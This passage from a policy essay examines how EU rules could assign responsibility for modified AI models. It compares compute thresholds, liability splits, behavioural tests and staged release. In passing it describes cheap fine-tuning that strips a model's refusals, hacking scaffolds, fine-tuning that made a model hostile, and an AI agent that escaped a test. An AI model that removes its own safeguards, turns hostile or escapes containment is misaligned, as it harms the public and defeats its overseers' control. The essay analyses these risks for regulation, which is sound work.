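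Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that legislators meant them to identify new frontier models and spare small firms, which they do fairly well, rather than to find missing safeguards. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, call such thresholds crude but value their clarity, since a business can work out in advance whether the rules cover it. They also praise an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines, under which a modifier would have become a provider if its work pushed the combined computation of the original training and the modification past 10^25 operations. That would have closed the gap that the final guidelines leave for models trained with just under 10^25.

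The reply justifies using thresholds for original developers and very large modifications, but someone still has to be responsible for inexpensive modifications. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the EU rules, lists fine-tuning among the areas where the rules' unclear scope may create loopholes.

### Three places to put the duty

Williams and colleagues, writing in March 2025 mainly about the EU and the UK, consider three options, which can be combined. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to limit the risks of modification, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

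Regulating modifiers lets the authorities act against whoever made the dangerous change. Even light duties, such as registration, would show regulators who modifies models and how. Aviation rules are somewhat similar. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate by showing that the whole aircraft is still safe with them. Small changes need less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate.

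The comparison is useful because a modified model's danger also depends on how the change interacts with the original. But aviation authorities have already certified the original aircraft, and few companies can rebuild one. By contrast, 10a Labs found more than 1,000 accounts that had published models with their refusals removed, and most of these accounts had published only one. A regulator could not inspect them all, and people who ignored the rules could keep their models private. Honest modifiers would bear most of the cost, and Williams and colleagues warn that small firms might leave the market. Many modifiers would also lack the information about the original model that they need for proper testing.

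Placing the duty on original developers avoids much of this, because they are few and well resourced, and many already do some of the work. A developer that hosts fine-tuning could vet its customers, watch for training data on weapons and withdraw access from anyone who weakened the safeguards. It could also make extra checks before allowing fine-tuning that uses more than a set share, such as 10 per cent, of the computation used to train the original model. EU law already requires sellers of some chemicals that can be used to make explosives to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases.

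Most of these controls are impractical for open weights. Even a hosting company could respond to such a duty by banning useful modifications or keeping customers' conversations for long periods to prove compliance. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid to the parent company. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this gap by holding responsible whoever has economic control of the work. For open-weight models, the most useful remaining duty is to test, before release, what a modifier could do with the model.

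Liability law doesn't require the government to predict which modifications will prove dangerous. It applies only once harm has occurred, so it places little burden on harmless projects. But a victim may be unable to prove which company was careless, courts develop the law slowly, and damages come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce, and it lets officials try out a requirement before making it compulsory.

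Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance in any case. When governments regulate original developers, they should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should also monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate a small group of them. The paper sketches a test for choosing that group:

1. The original model must already be regulated.
2. The modifier must have knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way, or have other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk.

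Modifiers who met both conditions would have to register and show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken measures to control it. They could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was safe even without its safeguards.

This test handles the earlier examples better than a compute threshold does. It would cover someone who spent $500 removing the refusals of a regulated model, but not a hospital that weakened them by accident. It would probably also cover a security firm whose scaffold made a model much better at hacking, because a large gain in a dangerous field is one of the suggested warning signs. It would miss a business that unknowingly made its model hostile, since the business would have no reason to suspect a problem. Criminals would not register, but a regulator could act against those it found before they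 caused harm.

The order of these recommendations is sensible, and the EU has since followed part of it through its Code of Practice. But Williams and colleagues want governments to look for evidence of harm from modified models before regulating modifiers. That evidence may never be found, because investigators often cannot identify the model behind an attack. Governments should therefore also count the results of worst-case tests as evidence, since these do not depend on catching an attacker.

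### Paying for harm that two parties helped to cause

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly settles who compensates a victim. Hacker and Holweg explain that it expressly covers software, including AI, and that member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer. That person is not liable for a defect in a part they did not change.

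The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, or a modified model treats an applicant unfairly, that person would need to rely on national law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped fill this gap.

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by running the original and modified models on the same inputs. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original's developer would be liable, and if both parties contributed to the harm, both could be. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which anyone can keep if the weights are open. For a hosted model, the victim would depend on the developer having kept a copy.

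Comparing the original model's output with the modified version's works well when an airline's chatbot starts inventing refund rules after the airline fine-tunes it. It works less well when someone removes a model's refusals. The original would refuse to explain how to make a poison and the modified version would comply, so the modifier would take all the blame. But the information came from the original, and its developer could easily have foreseen the modification. Hacker and Holweg accept elsewhere in the paper that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations. A court should therefore ask what the developer could have foreseen, as well as which version produced the output.

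They also want anyone who counts as a new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer under the directive. That would simplify the law, but more would depend on the AI Act's test. If courts relied on the one-third criterion alone, someone who removed a model's refusals using little compute could escape both sets of rules and be subject only to national negligence law.

### Alternatives to counting computation

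Pacchiardi and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research centre, propose that regulators instead look at how a modification changes a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg propose looking at what risks it creates. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at which part of the product it alters. The table applies each proposal, and the test from Williams and colleagues, to two modifications that a compute threshold would miss.

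| Proposal | Inexpensive fine-tuning that removes refusals | Scaffold that greatly improves hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Covered if deliberate and the original model is regulated | Covered if the builder has reason to expect an unacceptable risk |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Probably missed | Not treated as a change to the model |
| Hacker and Holweg | Covered if it creates a major risk | Unclear, and covered only if it creates a very serious risk |
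| Sun and colleagues | A change to the model, of unspecified importance | A change to the system, not the model |

#### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues would test the original and modified models on four broad abilities. These are attention and search, understanding and composing language, forming concepts and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They would then add up the differences:

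distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If fine-tuning raised all four scores by 0.5, the distance would be 2. The modified version would count as a new model if the distance passed a limit that policymakers would set. The study uses the sum rather than the largest single change because the sum reflects every ability and successive changes in the same direction add up.

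Removing a model's refusals would hardly change this distance. When Lermen and colleagues removed them from the largest Llama 2 model, its scores on two general tests moved by only about one percentage point. Training a model to do one dangerous task better might also have little effect on four such broad abilities.

The study's other method compares the two models' answers question by question, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means the models always agree, 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models would, and −1 means they always disagree. This method could detect narrower changes if the regulator chose suitable questions. But it is designed for multiple-choice tests, and models that refuse openly dangerous requests will often answer multiple-choice questions on the same subject, as the Llama 3 models did in the safety gap experiments.

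A direct measure of refusals would work much better, since the same Llama 2 model went from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing almost none. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's tendencies to the comparison but leave this for future work. A refusal test would be easy to add, although it would still miss misalignment that appears only in answers to harmless questions.

They admit that testing every modified model would be a moderate burden, so they propose experiments to test whether simpler measures, such as the amount and variety of training data, can predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee limits on the effects of a given amount of fine-tuning. A regulator should therefore be sceptical of a developer that claims to have allowed for all likely modifications without trying any of them.

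#### Scanning for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third criterion but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious new risks. Meeting either test would make a modifier a provider. Their legal argument is that without this check the AI Act would have an obvious gap, because someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hateful posts and publish the result, and neither that person nor the original developer would have to assess what the new model did.

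They divide modifications into insubstantial and substantial ones:

- Changing a model's standing instructions, connecting it to a document collection, or fine-tuning it lightly on well-chosen data is normally insubstantial.
- Extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or changing the weights to disable refusals is normally substantial.

Entirely new models and small models trained to imitate larger ones fall outside both classes. Their developers have the full duties of any other provider.

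Of the three alternatives, only this one clearly covers modifications that cheaply remove a model's refusals. It also distinguishes between uses of the same technique. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make the company a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might.

Scaffolds are harder to classify because a substantial modification generally involves a change to the weights, which scaffolds leave unchanged. Hacker and Holweg would count document search as a substantial modification only where the consequences could be catastrophic. They do not discuss hacking agents, but by the same reasoning, an agent able to shut down a power grid might qualify, while one that helped steal passwords probably would not.

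The scan's reliability depends on who does it. A modifier who removes refusals on purpose knows what the scan would find. A business that fine-tunes a model on flawed advice about car maintenance might see no serious risk, even though such data has made GPT-4o hostile. When Chen and colleagues asked leading AI models to predict such faults from the training data, the best did only moderately better than guessing. A small business doing a quick scan would probably be no better at predicting them.

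The scan could also cover too many people. In one of the paper's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. Hacker and Holweg consider the modification substantial because the data included personal information. Thousands of ordinary businesses train models on documents that mention people, so a regulator would need to limit the scan to much more serious dangers. Sun and colleagues object that separating substantial changes from insubstantial ones only moves the uncertainty to the word "substantial".

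#### Where the model ends

Sun and colleagues note that the EU has separate rules for models and systems but does not clearly define where one ends and the other begins. After reviewing academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, they propose that a model consists of its trained weights and the structure needed to run them. A system consists of a model, a way to receive inputs and deliver outputs, and any other parts. Under these definitions, standing instructions, document collections and an agent's memory belong to the system.

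Under the proposed definition, the small file that Volkov made to remove Llama 3's refusals is part of the model, because it holds trained weights that work only with the original ones. Someone who shared it therefore could not deny publishing a modified model on the grounds that the file is useless by itself. Switching off a separate filter would usually change the system but not the model, though filters with their own trained weights are a borderline case.

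The definition identifies what someone has changed but not whether the change is dangerous. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not determine when a modification creates a new model with duties attached. The definition could also help the builder of a dangerous scaffold argue that the rules for models do not apply.

A Chinese case shows that a court can still hold such a builder responsible. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such material, but according to Sun and colleagues, the court focused on how they had changed the model's instructions, set its safety limits and designed the app. The developers had appealed by January 2026. The case concerned obscenity, not AI safety, but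 the reasoning would also apply to a hacking agent, because its builder chose to direct an existing ability towards a harmful use.

### What open-weight developers could do before release

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for the research organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI focuses on the decision to release a model's weights. Its worst-case tests include fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, editing its weights, and giving auditors full access to it. Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model's training, the tools it can use or how they release it.

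The results place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even after likely modifications, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further protections, so the developer limits access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a danger line, so the developer suspends the release.

A capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may put an open-weight model in a higher zone. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop if testers find something alarming.

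The framework has no legal force. It also separates yellow from red by overall judgement rather than a fixed score, so a developer that wants to publish can interpret doubtful results generously. An outside body could reduce that problem by reviewing the choice of zone before release.

Tse and colleagues suggest that after a model is released, the websites that host it can vet users, monitor activity and record where modified versions came from. Intervening there is practical because a few sites handle much of the traffic. But restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. The framework calls for each business along the chain to have its own safety procedures, but it leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to cause harm.

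### Spending on resilience instead

Governments could put less effort into controlling modifications and more into limiting the damage that attackers can do. Tse and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Their examples include stronger computer security, public education about misinformation, and compulsory screening of DNA orders so that manufacturers do not supply the parts of a dangerous pathogen.

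There is a good case for protecting potential targets directly. A hospital with well-maintained software and working backups is safer whether an intruder uses a modified open-weight model, tricks a hosted one or writes the attack by hand. It is also safer if a developer's own agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did. Nobody has to identify the modifier or predict the modification, and the protection works against attackers in countries that ignore foreign law. Open-weight models can also help defenders.

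The short gap between closed and open-weight models strengthens the argument. If a dangerous ability appears in open-weight models within about half a year, restricting the first model that has it mainly delays public access. The delay does little good unless somebody uses the time to repair software or improve DNA screening.

Resilience is a weaker replacement for rules on developers. Defenders need to know which threats to prepare for, and worst-case tests before release are one of the few ways to find out. Some of the best protections, such as compulsory DNA checks, are themselves regulations, so spending cannot fully replace legal duties. Repairs can take years in places such as small hospitals that cannot easily replace old equipment. Without other rules, the public would pay for defences against risks that developers and modifiers created.

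Tse and colleagues treat resilience as one part of the decision to release a model. In their framework, a release is unacceptable when the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. But a developer cannot publish weights in only one country. Judging the risk by the richest countries' defences exposes everyone else to a danger they cannot absorb, while a developer that waits for the least prepared country may never publish a very capable model. Tse and colleagues do not specify whose resilience should set the standard.
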